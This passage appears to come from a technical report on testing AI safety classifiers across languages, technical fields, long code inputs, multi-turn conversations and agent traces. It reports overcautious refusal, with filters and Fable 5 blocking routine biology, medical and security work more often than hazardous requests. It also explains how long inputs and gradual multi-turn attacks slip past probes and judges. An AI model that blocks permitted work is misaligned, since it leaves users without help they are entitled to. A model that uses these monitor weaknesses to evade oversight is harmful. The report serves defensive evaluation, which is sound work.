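| Average of 22 systems | 87.3 | 81.6 | 50.9 | 80.3 | 71.3 |
| Random guessing | 58 | 58 | 22 | 45 | 45 |

Without the sensitive prompts, local subjects lowered scores in English by 7 points instead of 36, and some of that drop must come from the lower share of harmful items. On the same prompts, changing the language lowered scores by 9 points. So language seems to matter at least as much as local subjects, and the two together lower scores more than either alone. These figures are averages, and products differed widely. Llama Guard 4 lost 17 points on local subjects in English, which suggests a real weakness, while Gemma-3 lost almost nothing.

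Tasawong and colleagues consider results that exclude sensitive prompts less important, because handling such prompts is the main challenge in cultural safety. Classifiers do have to handle these prompts in use. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 2.1% of the clearly safe English prompts, but 10.3% of the safe and sensitive prompts together. Whether the extra flags are errors depends on the developer's policy, and a company that sends disputed requests to a human reviewer might want them.

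Myanmar's results are too noisy to use. Only eight of its 215 "things not to do" prompts were harmful, so a single prompt changes recall by 12.5 points. The averages weight each country equally, so this noise affects them too.

Llama Guard 3 8B scored higher in English on the festival and landmark prompts (97.3) than on the general prompts (93.9), so local names alone don't seem to confuse it when the intent is clear. But at the standard threshold, its recall was lower on the festival and landmark prompts (about 60%, compared with 79%), as was its false positive rate (0.1%, compared with 12%). The model gave lower scores to both harmful and harmless prompts, so a lower threshold would recover much of the lost recall.

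Some of the misses may reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful. Recall was lowest on prompts about Thailand, at about 32%. The published misses include a request to mock a Bangkok museum as creepy and a request for a rude way to scold subordinates. The annotators labelled both harmful, but many companies' policies would allow them. Developers could separate these cases from real failures by relabelling the prompts under their own policy, as with public datasets in a held-out-source test.

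### Bad translations and prompts that fail in one language

When a classifier does slightly worse in Bengali overall, a few prompts may account for most of the difference. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find such prompts in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* Their study measures whether chat models refuse harmful requests. It does not test separate safety classifiers, so its results are not direct evidence about guard models or probes, but the same method can be applied to them.

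The team used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages. They collected ten answers to each prompt from 61 model configurations, meaning GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models at various settings for randomness. GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million answers. The team then fitted a formula from educational testing, where examiners use it to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of each question:

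P(safe answer) = σ( αᵢ · [ (θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL) ] )

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θⱼ | How safe model *j* is in general |
| δⱼL | How much safer or less safe model *j* is in language *L* than in English |
| βᵢ | How hard prompt *i* is to handle safely in English |
| γL | How much harder language *L* makes every prompt |
| τᵢL | How much harder prompt *i* is in language *L*, beyond what the other terms explain |
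| αᵢ | How sharply prompt *i* separates safer models from less safe ones |
| σ | The same function as in a probe's score, which keeps the result between 0 and 1 |

Suppose a model has θ = 2 and a prompt has β = −0.5 and α = 1. In English, the three language terms are zero by definition, so the chance of a safe answer is σ(2.5), or 92%. In Swahili, if δ = −0.3, γ = 0.2 and τ = 0, the chance is σ(2.0), or 88%. If this prompt instead has τ = 1.5, the chance falls to 62%. An average over all the Swahili prompts would show a small decline but would not identify the prompt that caused it.

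The data alone can't determine how much of a problem comes from the language and how much from its prompts, because adding 1 to a language's γ and subtracting 1 from every τ in that language leaves all the formula's predictions unchanged. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues picked 40 prompts that behaved similarly in every language and held their τ close to zero. They also assumed that most other values of τ are small. The split between language and prompt depends partly on these choices.

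Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but bad translations were common among the most extreme cases. For example, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", and "roofie a drink" had become "steal a drink". Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translations and found problems in 11%, although MultiJail had been presented as natively translated. They also examined 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and saw a cultural mismatch in 12, such as an American slur or a reference to the FBI that means less elsewhere.

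English had the most unsafe answers of any language in 22 of the 61 configurations. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of answers were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Most of the models appear several times at different settings, so the 22 configurations represent far fewer separate models. But English also had the most unsafe answers in 22 of 53 configurations on a second dataset. Eight of the Grok configurations no longer showed this pattern there, while eight GPT ones did.

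A model might seem safer in Bengali only because it failed to understand the question. Zhang and colleagues checked this for Grok and found signs of incomprehension in 2.2% of answers, too few to explain the difference in safety. Incomprehension is a bigger problem with weaker models. Azime and colleagues found that models often failed to help with harmful requests in African languages because their replies were broken or irrelevant. Such replies would be recorded as safe in a simple count.

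Fitting the full formula requires results from many models, but a developer usually has one classifier to test. A simpler method is to run four or five classifiers on the translated pairs and list the prompts that most of them flag in English but miss in translation. A native speaker should check those translations first, because they are likely to contain mistakes like "warm a car".

### Mixed languages

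There is less evidence about mixed languages. The Southeast Asian and African benchmarks report results for one language at a time. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that chat models become less safe when a jailbreak mixes several languages, but that work concerns deliberate attacks on the main model. It doesn't show how often a classifier makes mistakes on messages from someone who ordinarily writes half in Tagalog and half in English.

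A developer can measure this with three versions of each prompt: one in each of two languages and one that mixes them. People who mix the two languages every day should write the mixed version, using their normal spelling, since a program that swaps random words produces text nobody would type. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters, for example, and a classifier trained on Hindi script may never have seen Hindi written that way.

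Suppose that a classifier catches 90 of 100 harmful prompts in English, 80 in Tagalog and 65 in a mix of the two. If mixing did no harm, recall on the mixed version would probably be between 80% and 90%. The developer next looks at the prompts that the classifier catches in both English and Tagalog. If there are 76 of these and it misses 18 of them in the mixed version, mixing is the likely cause of those 18 misses, so they are the ones to study. The harmless prompts need the same three versions, because unusual spelling could also cause false alarms.

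### Training data, regional models and local classifiers

The most direct fix is to translate existing safety data and train on it. *IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten Indian languages, using Google's translation service and a small Gemma model. F1 on prompts was 0.891 in English and averaged 0.879 in the ten languages, a much smaller gap than in most guard models. In six related languages absent from the training data, F1 ranged from 0.753 in Konkani to 0.839 in Nepali. Training on some languages appears to help with related ones, but a developer can't assume that it helps them all equally.

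These scores are probably too high, because the training and test prompts come from the same collection and went through the same translation service. A model that had learned the patterns of machine-translated Tamil would do well on both. The average F1 was slightly lower on prompts about local culture (0.852) than on general ones (0.867).

The paper's claim about false alarms doesn't hold up. Bramhecha and colleagues report that the model wrongly flagged 0% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, the set with alarming words. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones, but the published percentages are consistent only if the evaluation counted a single prompt as harmless. The model flagged about 263 prompts. Since only 200 are harmful, at least 63 of the flags were false alarms, a false positive rate of at least 25%.

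Training on more languages doesn't guarantee good results either. PolyGuard's training data covers 17 languages, but PolyGuard-Qwen 8B had a false positive rate of over 30% in every language in the recall table above, including English.

Local data can make even a small classifier useful. Azime and colleagues trained a model with 270 million parameters on their African data and report results competitive with guard models up to 30 times larger. They also fine-tuned Tiny Aya Earth, a small general model, on prompts paired with suitable replies, which raised its weighted F1 at labelling African-language prompts from 75.5% to 86.8%. The test scenarios were new, but Grok 3 wrote both the training and the test prompts, so part of the gain may come from learning Grok 3's style.

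LionGuard 2, a lightweight classifier built for Singapore, caught 83% of harmful prompts in Malay but only 43% in Tamil, though both are official languages there. It caught 15% in Burmese, which is not an official language. A local classifier can suit a product that serves one country, provided the developer tests it in each of that country's languages.

The easiest remedy for a prompted judge is to name the country in its instructions. Tasawong and colleagues asked three general models to consider local norms and told them which country each prompt concerned. On the "things not to do" prompts in Southeast Asian languages, AUPRC rose by 7.3 points for Gemma-SEA-LION, a model with extra training on text from the region. It fell by 2.7 points for Llama 3.3 70B and by 1.5 for GPT-4o. They conclude that the instruction works only if the model already knows the culture. That seems plausible, but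 they didn't test the instruction on the ordinary Gemma-3 model. Without the instruction, Gemma-3 and SEA-LION had almost the same scores, so the regional training may not explain SEA-LION's gain.

A developer could also translate every input into English before classifying it. The English columns in the tables show roughly the best this could achieve, because people wrote or checked those versions. A live system would have to use machine translation, and a classifier given a mistranslation such as "warm a car" cannot recover the original request.

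A developer serving many countries might reasonably start with a general model or a multilingual guard model, then add local training data for the languages in which it performs poorly. For a single country, it makes sense to compare a local classifier with both kinds of model before choosing.

### Building a test for each language

The test needs native speakers as authors, because translated prompts carry over English subjects and phrasing.

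1. Ask native speakers to write harmful and harmless prompts about the same local subjects directly in their own language. Let them write as they would to a chatbot, including any mixing of languages.
2. Add a smaller set of translated general prompts, to allow direct comparison with English. Have one native speaker correct each translation and a second confirm that the harmful part has survived. Report how many translations failed this check.
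3. Have at least three local people label every prompt independently under the developer's policy. Keep disputed prompts as a separate slice and report results with and without them.
4. Record how far the annotators agreed before any discussion. Azime and colleagues asked annotators with low agreement to review their labels, and the final agreement was nearly perfect, so that figure says little about how clear the cases were at first.
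5. Run the classifier at the threshold planned for release. Report recall, the false positive rate and the share of missing verdicts for each language, since an average can hide a language in which the classifier catches nothing.

The test set for each language also needs enough harmless text written by local people. Testers can use this text to measure the classifier's false alarms and to check whether an anomaly detector running alongside the classifier flags ordinary Swahili just because it is unfamiliar.

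## Testing technical subjects, expert users and long code inputs

Specialist English can differ from a classifier's training data as much as another language does. A dangerous request may contain no alarming words, because the danger lies in a protein sequence or a few lines of code that only a specialist would recognise. Specialists also routinely use alarming words in legitimate work, as when toxicologists write about lethal doses or security engineers write about exploits. A classifier that has learned to associate such words with harm will miss the dangerous request and flag the legitimate work, and changing its threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other.

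*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on both problems. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks with a hidden hazard. One routine task is a request for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. One hazardous task is a request, in ordinary laboratory language, for help producing a protein that turns out to be toxic. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

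Most refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model had started work. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model itself declined another 4%. Combinations that refused many routine tasks also refused many hazardous ones (a correlation of 0.91), which suggests that the wording triggered both. The test is difficult for any filter that relies on words, because the routine tasks are full of terms like "pathogen" and the writers kept such terms out of the hazardous ones. The refusal rates are therefore a poor guide to everyday traffic. Not every refusal of a routine task is a mistake, since a cautious provider might reasonably block some published research methods. But a filter that assessed the biology itself should have refused the hazardous tasks more often than the routine ones, whereas the hazardous tasks were refused less often.

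Security work shows a similar pattern. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) covers 2,390 conversations from a competition in which every participant was defending computer systems. Three models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of similar prompts without them. These refusals came from the models themselves rather than a separate classifier, so they are only indirect evidence about guard models.

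### Hard negatives and the people who write them

A hard negative is a harmless item that closely resembles a harmful one. Without hard negatives, a test can make a classifier look much more precise than it will be for specialists. In their study of probes for Google's Gemini models, Kramár and colleagues used hard negatives such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax data breach happened, requests to check code for vulnerabilities, and questions from students on security training sites. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a judge, flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts but 14.1% of the hard negatives.

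Specialists need to write and label such items. A general annotator who can't tell a textbook procedure from a dangerous one will probably judge by the vocabulary, so the test labels will repeat the classifier's mistake. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts select and label their short hard negatives. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, trainers with master's degrees and doctorates in biology helped create and check the company's evaluation data.

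Even specialists need a written policy, because much technical work is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both good and harmful ends. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What the classifier should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
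| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, reverse engineering of malware | Allow |

A penetration tester's request counts as harmful under this policy, but a vendor that sells to security firms might label it harmless. Labels can also depend on which of a company's documents the annotator reads. The list above classifies reverse engineering of malware as benign, but Anthropic's help page *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* warns that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. An annotator who took that warning as policy would label such requests harmful and count fewer false alarms.

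The correct label can also depend on the user. Text rarely proves that a penetration tester has permission, so some developers check users separately. Anthropic gives verified security professionals access with less blocking. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* describes a biology research model that the company offers only to qualified scientists at trusted organisations. A developer that offers several levels of access needs a separate set of labels for each, because a request to write an exploit may be acceptable at one level but not another.

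A specialist test set could be built like this:

1. Ask working specialists for requests from their own recent work, with the abbreviations, code and data files they would normally include. These become the hard negatives.
2. For each one, have a specialist write the closest request that the policy forbids, on the same subject and in the same professional tone. Store these securely. Wintermute and colleagues published only two of their 107 tasks.
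3. As in the genre and language tests, have two specialists label everything independently, and keep disputed items as a separate slice.
4. Present some items in different notations. Chemists may identify a molecule by its common name, a registry number or a string of characters that encodes its structure. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) presents each of 282 molecules, from benign to banned, in four such notations. If the verdict changes with the notation, the classifier is not identifying the substance reliably.
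5. Add a few requests that any sensible policy would forbid, as a control.

*RefusalBench* (2026) includes such a control, with 15 clearly harmful prompts alongside its 141 biology prompts. According to the paper, a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the 15. Fifteen prompts are too few to confirm that rate, because a classifier with a true recall of 82% would still catch all of them about one time in twenty. But the control would reveal a classifier that someone had accidentally switched off, which would otherwise score perfectly on hard negatives.

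### Guard models in law, finance and other fields

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares classifiers across professional fields. Its dataset is separate from PolyGuard, the multilingual guard model in the language tests above. The researchers collected more than 150 policy documents from sources such as bar associations, financial regulators and technology companies, and used GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 rules. Language models with weak safety training then wrote examples that break each rule. For each harmful example, a model also wrote a harmless one on the same topic. The dataset contains over 100,000 examples in eight fields: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation.

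Kang and colleagues tested 19 classifiers. The table gives F1 scores for seven of them and averages calculated from the published results for all 19. It leaves out general regulation and includes only one of several sub-fields for social media (messaging) and for human resources (service companies).

| Classifier | Messaging | Human resources | Finance | Law | Education | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
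|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 71.1 | 80.1 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 77.0 | 86.5 | 76.4 | 69.4 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| LLM Guard with GPT-4o | 76.8 | 71.2 | 85.9 | 71.0 | 62.9 | 49.0 | 83.9 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 49.7 | 52.5 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 44.7 | 51.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 61.2 | 27.4 | 49.6 | 44.2 | 28.6 | 13.8 | 81.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 36.3 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
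| Azure AI Content Safety | 20.2 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Average of all 19 | 46.9 | 44.3 | 46.1 | 37.9 | 38.6 | 35.1 | 63.0 |

The average score is highest in cybersecurity and lowest in code generation, although both fields concern software. One likely reason is that the cybersecurity examples are about malware and phishing, while many of the code examples concern insecure or biased programs, which may not contain any alarming words. The best score in code generation was 64.0. A classifier that flagged every example would score about 67 if half of the examples are harmful, as the pairing implies.

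A classifier can do very well in one technical field and fail in another. Llama Guard 3 8B had an F1 score of 81.6 in cybersecurity but only 13.8 in code generation, where it caught 7.5% of the harmful examples. A classifier with high recall can also flag many harmless examples. Llama Guard 2 caught 86.6% of the harmful examples in law, but its F1 score of 62.2 implies that roughly half of its flags were wrong.

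Newer versions of Llama Guard weren't reliably better. In human resources, F1 was 52.5 for Llama Guard 2, 27.4 for Llama Guard 3 8B and 36.3 for Llama Guard 4. On messaging, both later versions did better than Llama Guard 2. A developer who upgrades a guard model should therefore repeat the test in every field.

Some of these failures occur because the test and the guard model have different rules about what counts as harmful. A guard model's fixed list of harms may not include a forged court filing or help with cheating in an exam. Azure's classifier scored close to zero in most professional fields, probably because it was never meant to cover them. A buyer in law or finance needs to know about that gap, but the low scores don't show that the classifier has trouble with legal language. Language models wrote both halves of every pair, so the test may miss subtler cases that a lawyer or an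 accountant would think of.

### False alarms on legitimate biology and medicine

A classifier that flags little traffic overall can still flag many of scientists' requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues compared an activation probe with two fine-tuned classifiers, setting all three to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. The probe still flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the others did, though the paper does not give the rates.

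Anthropic's final system flags 0.05% of requests, or 500 in a million. Suppose that working biologists send 5,000 of that million and that half of the flags are on their requests. The system would then block 250 of their requests, or 5%, a hundred times the overall rate. These proportions are invented, but any developer with scientific users can measure the real ones by sampling their traffic separately.

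Claude Fable 5 shows how far a broad block can reach. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, gave the model standard medical questions, with these refusal rates:

| Test | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing exam (MedQA) | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| Questions about research abstracts (PubMedQA) | 1,000 | 20.0% |
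| Specialist board exams (MedXpertQA, text) | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| Rare disease diagnosis (RareBench) | 1,122 | 99.4% |

Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any of these tests. On the licensing exam, Fable 5 mostly refused basic science questions. Questions from the exam's first, preclinical stage made up 92% of its refusals but only 45% of the questions it answered.

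Rewording made little difference. When Okonkwo and colleagues removed a line that described the model as an assistant to a specialist physician, Fable 5 still refused 90.7% of the rare disease cases it had refused before. The rate was 99.7% in one collection, which had many inherited metabolic disorders in children, and 48.8% in another, where the cases it answered were mostly adult autoimmune diseases. (The paper attributes these two rates to the original wording, but the rates for all the collections add up to the total refusals after rewording.) Similar cases could also get different verdicts. Fable 5 answered two of the three Marfan syndrome cases in one collection and refused the other.

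Okonkwo and colleagues could not establish the cause, and noted that routine diagnosis doesn't resemble the dangerous biology that Anthropic had said it was targeting. A month later, Anthropic explained that it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. That policy probably accounts for most of the refusals. If so, the refusals are better evidence of how broad the rule was than of how well the classifier applied it.

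Anthropic consulted experts inside and outside the company when it narrowed the rule in August 2026. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so Anthropic doesn't consider Fable 5 usable yet for professional biology research. A test for this classifier therefore needs two groups of harmless biology requests, one that the policy allows and one that it blocks on purpose. Only flags in the first group are classifier errors. Flags in the second group still leave users with a weaker model, but retraining the classifier under the same rule won't remove those flags.

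### How the Gemini study divided its data

To detect requests for help with cyberattacks, Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts, then tested them on much longer prompts and on conversations with several turns.

| Kind of text | Used for training | Used to set the threshold | Used for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless prompts, short | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hard negatives, short | Yes | No | Yes |
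| Hard negatives, multi-turn | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless coding requests, long | No | No | Yes |
| Attack requests, short | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attack requests, multi-turn | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attack requests, long | No | No | Yes |
| Two sets of jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |

Training, threshold setting and testing share no prompts. The ordinary prompts for training came from one Google product, and the user traffic for threshold setting and testing came from a different one. The threshold was set using only non-coding prompts, while the test used only coding prompts.

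Long inputs are absent from the training data because of their cost. The harmless ones in the test average over 900,000 tokens. The team made these synthetic inputs by joining a real coding request to publicly available code on a related subject, and built the long attack requests in a similar way from harmful requests. The harm is in a short request beside the code, so the test doesn't cover a harmful purpose that emerges from the code as a whole.

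Lengthening a text doesn't make it new. The team removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attack requests because each contained a request that was also in the short training data.

The table gives the main results as percentages. "Flagged" means harmless text that the classifier flagged, and "missed" means attack requests that it did not flag.

| Classifier | Short hard negatives flagged | Short attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
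|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 11.4 | 13.7 | 0.5 | 99.1 | 8.2 | 63.3 |
| Attention probe | 10.1 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 87.9 | 3.3 | 35.9 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 7.0 | 9.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 29.3 |
| Moving-average probe | 16.8 | 11.4 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 75.4 | 5.4 |
| Maximum probe | 6.0 | 9.5 | 82.1 | 0.0 | 9.8 | 20.8 |
| Rolling probe (selected) | 6.7 | 8.6 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 11.5 | 26.3 |
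| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as judge | 25.5 | 11.4 | 0.2 | 55.4 | 14.8 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, as judge | 14.1 | 8.6 | 0.7 | 6.1 | 19.7 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judge | 6.7 | 16.0 | 0.2 | 13.4 | 13.1 | 20.8 |

### Why long inputs defeat a simple probe

The averaging probe missed 13.7% of short attack requests and 99.1% of long ones. The cause is arithmetic. Suppose a probe gives every token in a harmful passage a score of +6 and every other token −2, and flags a text if the average is above zero. In a prompt of 100 tokens, half of them harmful, the average is

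(50 × 6 − 50 × 2) / 100 = +2

and the probe flags it. If the same 50 harmful tokens are in an input of 100,000 tokens, the average is

(50 × 6 − 99,950 × 2) / 100,000 = −1.996

A completely harmless input would score −2, so the two are almost impossible to tell apart. With these scores, the probe catches the passage only if it makes up more than a quarter of the text.

An attention probe uses a weighted average and learns to give suspicious tokens more weight, but this helps less as the input gets longer. If each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 50 harmful tokens in an input of 100,000 tokens have a third of the total weight. The average is then about +0.7, high enough to flag the input. In an input of 900,000 tokens, their share falls to about 5% and the average to −1.6. Kramár and colleagues' attention probe missed 87.9% of long attack requests.

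Taking the highest token score instead of the average solves the dilution problem, because a passage that scores +6 still scores +6 in a longer input. But a long input also has more harmless tokens that could score high by accident. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and token scores are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 0.01% for a 100-token prompt and 59% for a 900,000-token input. The maximum probe in the table has 20 scoring units, called heads, and adds up the highest score from each. It caught every long attack request but flagged 82.1% of harmless long inputs. A version with fewer heads flagged 7.8%.

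The moving-average probe is a compromise that Cunningham and colleagues proposed in their earlier work on cheap classifiers. It reads the text in order and updates a running score:

new running score = ½ · current token's score + ½ · previous running score

The final score is the highest value the running score reaches. One stray high-scoring token has less effect than under a plain maximum, but each new token counts for half of the running score, so two or three in a row are enough to raise it sharply. In the Gemini study, this probe missed 1.7% of long attack requests but flagged 13.5% of harmless long inputs.

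The design that Kramár and colleagues selected, here called the rolling probe, averages over every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of those averages. In the invented example, a run inside the harmful passage averages +6. A run with one stray high score averages (6 − 9 × 2) / 10 = −1.2 and causes no alarm. The real probe also gives suspicious tokens more weight within each run:

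score = the highest value, over all runs, of ( Σ αⱼ·vⱼ ) / ( Σ αⱼ )

where *v* is a token's score and α its learned weight. With no long inputs in its training data, it missed 3.0% of long attack requests and flagged 1.2% of harmless long inputs.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic used a similar remedy. They trained the probe on averages over 16 consecutive tokens so that one token with an unusually high score could not cause a flag. More attacks got through without this averaging. But the comparison used inputs of at most 20,000 tokens, so it doesn't show how well the probe would work on a whole codebase.

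Training directly on long inputs worked slightly better than the new design. It cut the attention probe's misses from 87.9% to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much, largely because the activations for inputs of up to a million tokens don't fit in the training hardware's memory. A developer who trains one probe for each new model might accept that cost. It would have been much harder to justify for each of the about 2,500 probe designs that Kramár and colleagues tried using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score.

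The 3.0% is probably a little optimistic, because the team picked the rolling probe as their main design after comparing designs on the test data. Their earlier selection step was sound: they trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the run that did best on the validation data, which is also used to set the threshold. The percentages also imply that there were only 231 long attack requests, so 3.0% represents seven misses. Choosing the design on test data or the small sample could explain the difference between 3.0% and 1.3%, but the difference between 3.0% and 99.1% is far too large for either to explain.

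A developer can run a smaller version of this test on any classifier by placing each of a few hundred short harmful and harmless prompts, all absent from the training data, at the start, middle and end of real code files. The developer can then vary the total length from 1,000 tokens to the longest input the product accepts. If recall falls as length increases, that suggests dilution, while a rising false positive rate suggests that isolated high scores are causing the flags. For a guard model, the developer should also check whether the software silently cuts off long inputs, because the missing text can't affect the result.

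### Probes and judges on harmless security questions

On short hard negatives, the rolling probe and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had a false positive rate of 6.7%. Flash had twice that rate, and Flash-Lite, the cheapest of the three judges, had almost four times that rate. But Pro also missed 16.0% of short attack requests, compared with 8.6% for both Flash and the rolling probe.

This comparison gives the probes an advantage, because their training data included short hard negatives labelled by cybersecurity experts, while the judges had only a written prompt. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other prompts for the judges. Some reduced false alarms and others reduced misses, but none reduced both. Fine-tuning a judge on the same hard negatives might narrow the gap, though the judge would then be a guard model.

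The samples are also small. The percentages imply 149 short hard negatives, of which the rolling probe flagged 10 and Flash flagged 21. Chance could explain a good part of that difference. The 95% interval for the rolling probe's false positive rate alone runs from about 4% to 12%.

All of these rates are much higher than those for ordinary traffic. The rolling probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, about a tenth of its rate on hard negatives. For Flash, the fraction was closer to a fiftieth. When setting the threshold, Kramár and colleagues give false alarms on hard negatives far less weight than false alarms on ordinary prompts. That is reasonable for a general assistant, where few users ask about security, but a company that sells a coding tool to security teams would need to give false alarms on hard negatives more weight.

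### Conversations that become harmful over several turns

None of the methods handled multi-turn conversations well. In these tests, attacks start with harmless or ambiguous security questions and later become openly malicious, while the hard negatives start similarly but stay harmless. The rolling probe missed 26.3% of the attacks. Training the attention probe on long inputs had nearly eliminated its misses on long inputs, but it still missed 29.3% of the multi-turn attacks, so length alone doesn't explain the problem.

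The two probes that missed the fewest multi-turn attacks also flagged most of the harmless conversations. The moving-average probe missed 5.4% of attacks but flagged 75.4% of harmless conversations, and one version of the maximum probe missed 2.7% and flagged 70.5%. Flash had the best balance among the judges, but it missed 13.5% of attacks and flagged 19.7% of harmless conversations. With only 61 harmless conversations, one verdict changes a false positive rate by 1.6 percentage points, so small differences between methods mean little.

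Lack of training data may be part of the cause. The published breakdown of the training set lists 41 multi-turn attacks out of 3,175 items. Many of the harmless training conversations were made by joining unrelated single-turn exchanges. A probe trained on those could learn another shortcut, which is to treat a conversation as suspicious because it stays on one subject.

Labels also cause difficulty because they normally apply to a whole conversation. If a conversation is labelled harmful but its first nine turns are innocent, ordinary training penalises a probe for giving those turns a low score. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues reduced this problem by giving most weight in training to the parts of a conversation that the probe scores as most harmful. The probe can then score an innocent opening as harmless and raise its score later. This method reduced successful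 attacks in their tests, but they did not try it on the Gemini conversations.

For a multi-turn test, specialists should label each turn and mark the first one at which the policy would justify a flag. The developer runs the classifier after every turn and counts three outcomes separately: flags before the marked turn, flags at or soon after it, and conversations the classifier never flags. An early flag interrupts someone who has done nothing wrong yet, even if the conversation later turns out to be an attack.

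### What a cascade costs and how much it helps

In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues built, the rolling probe is the first stage and a Gemini judge is the second. For the average cost per input, Cunningham and colleagues give this formula in their work on cheap classifiers:

total cost = cost of first stage + *f* × cost of second stage

where *f* is the share of inputs that the first stage passes on. If the judge costs 1 unit and the probe 0.0001, passing on 8% of inputs costs about 0.08 units, a twelfth of the cost of sending everything to the judge.

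Figures from *Constitutional Classifiers++* show why the first stage has to use little compute. In Anthropic's earlier cascade, the first stage was a small language model that used about a third as much compute as the second stage and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade took 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, more than three quarters of it for the first stage. Replacing the small model with a probe that uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% reduces the total to about 0.055 units, which matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

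A cascade can also make fewer errors than either of its parts. In the Gemini test, the weighted average of all the error rates was 2.0% for Flash alone and 2.6% for the rolling probe alone. Passing about 8% of inputs from the probe to Flash gave a lower error than either, and a cheaper setting still beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. This is probably because the probe and Flash make different mistakes. When the probe is very confident, it is sometimes right about inputs that Flash would have got wrong. Pro, a larger judge, was a worse second stage than Flash at every level of spending.

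The cost saving is well established, but the accuracy gain is not. Kramár and colleagues warn that the 95% intervals for most settings overlap. The intervals for probes and judges also measure different things. A probe's interval shows how much the result would vary with another 100 random starting points, but leaves out the effect of a limited test set, which is all that a judge's interval covers. The team also identified the best cascade settings from test results, which makes the accuracy gain look somewhat larger than it would be on new data.

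The weighted average can also hide a failure on one kind of text. The judge can't correct the probe's confident mistakes, and Flash on its own missed about one in seven multi-turn attacks. A developer should report the cascade's recall and false positive rate separately for short prompts, long inputs and multi-turn conversations, and the share of each that the probe sends to the judge. If only 1% of multi-turn attacks reach the judge, a better judge will hardly help, and the developer needs to retrain the probe or widen its uncertain range.

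## Testing records of agents using tools

A multi-turn chat is at least made of sentences. An agent trace also contains tool definitions, function calls and returned data, and the agent can do damage that none of its replies mention. Most guard models learned from prompts and replies, so much of a trace is unfamiliar input to them. In this invented example, a sales manager gives an office agent a routine job:

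| Part of the trace | Content | What is new to a chat classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definition | `get_customer(id)` returns a name, address and card number | Descriptions written for software |
| Tool definition | `share_file(file, audience)` makes the file public if `audience` is missing | A rule in a default setting |
| Request | Make a report on our ten biggest customers and share it with the sales team | Nothing |
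| Tool call | `get_customer(id=[1, …, 10])` | Structured arguments |
| Returned data | Ten records, including card numbers | Raw data that nobody wrote as prose |
| Tool call | `share_file(file="top10.csv")` | Harm caused by a missing argument |
| Final reply | The report is ready and the sales team can see it | Nothing |

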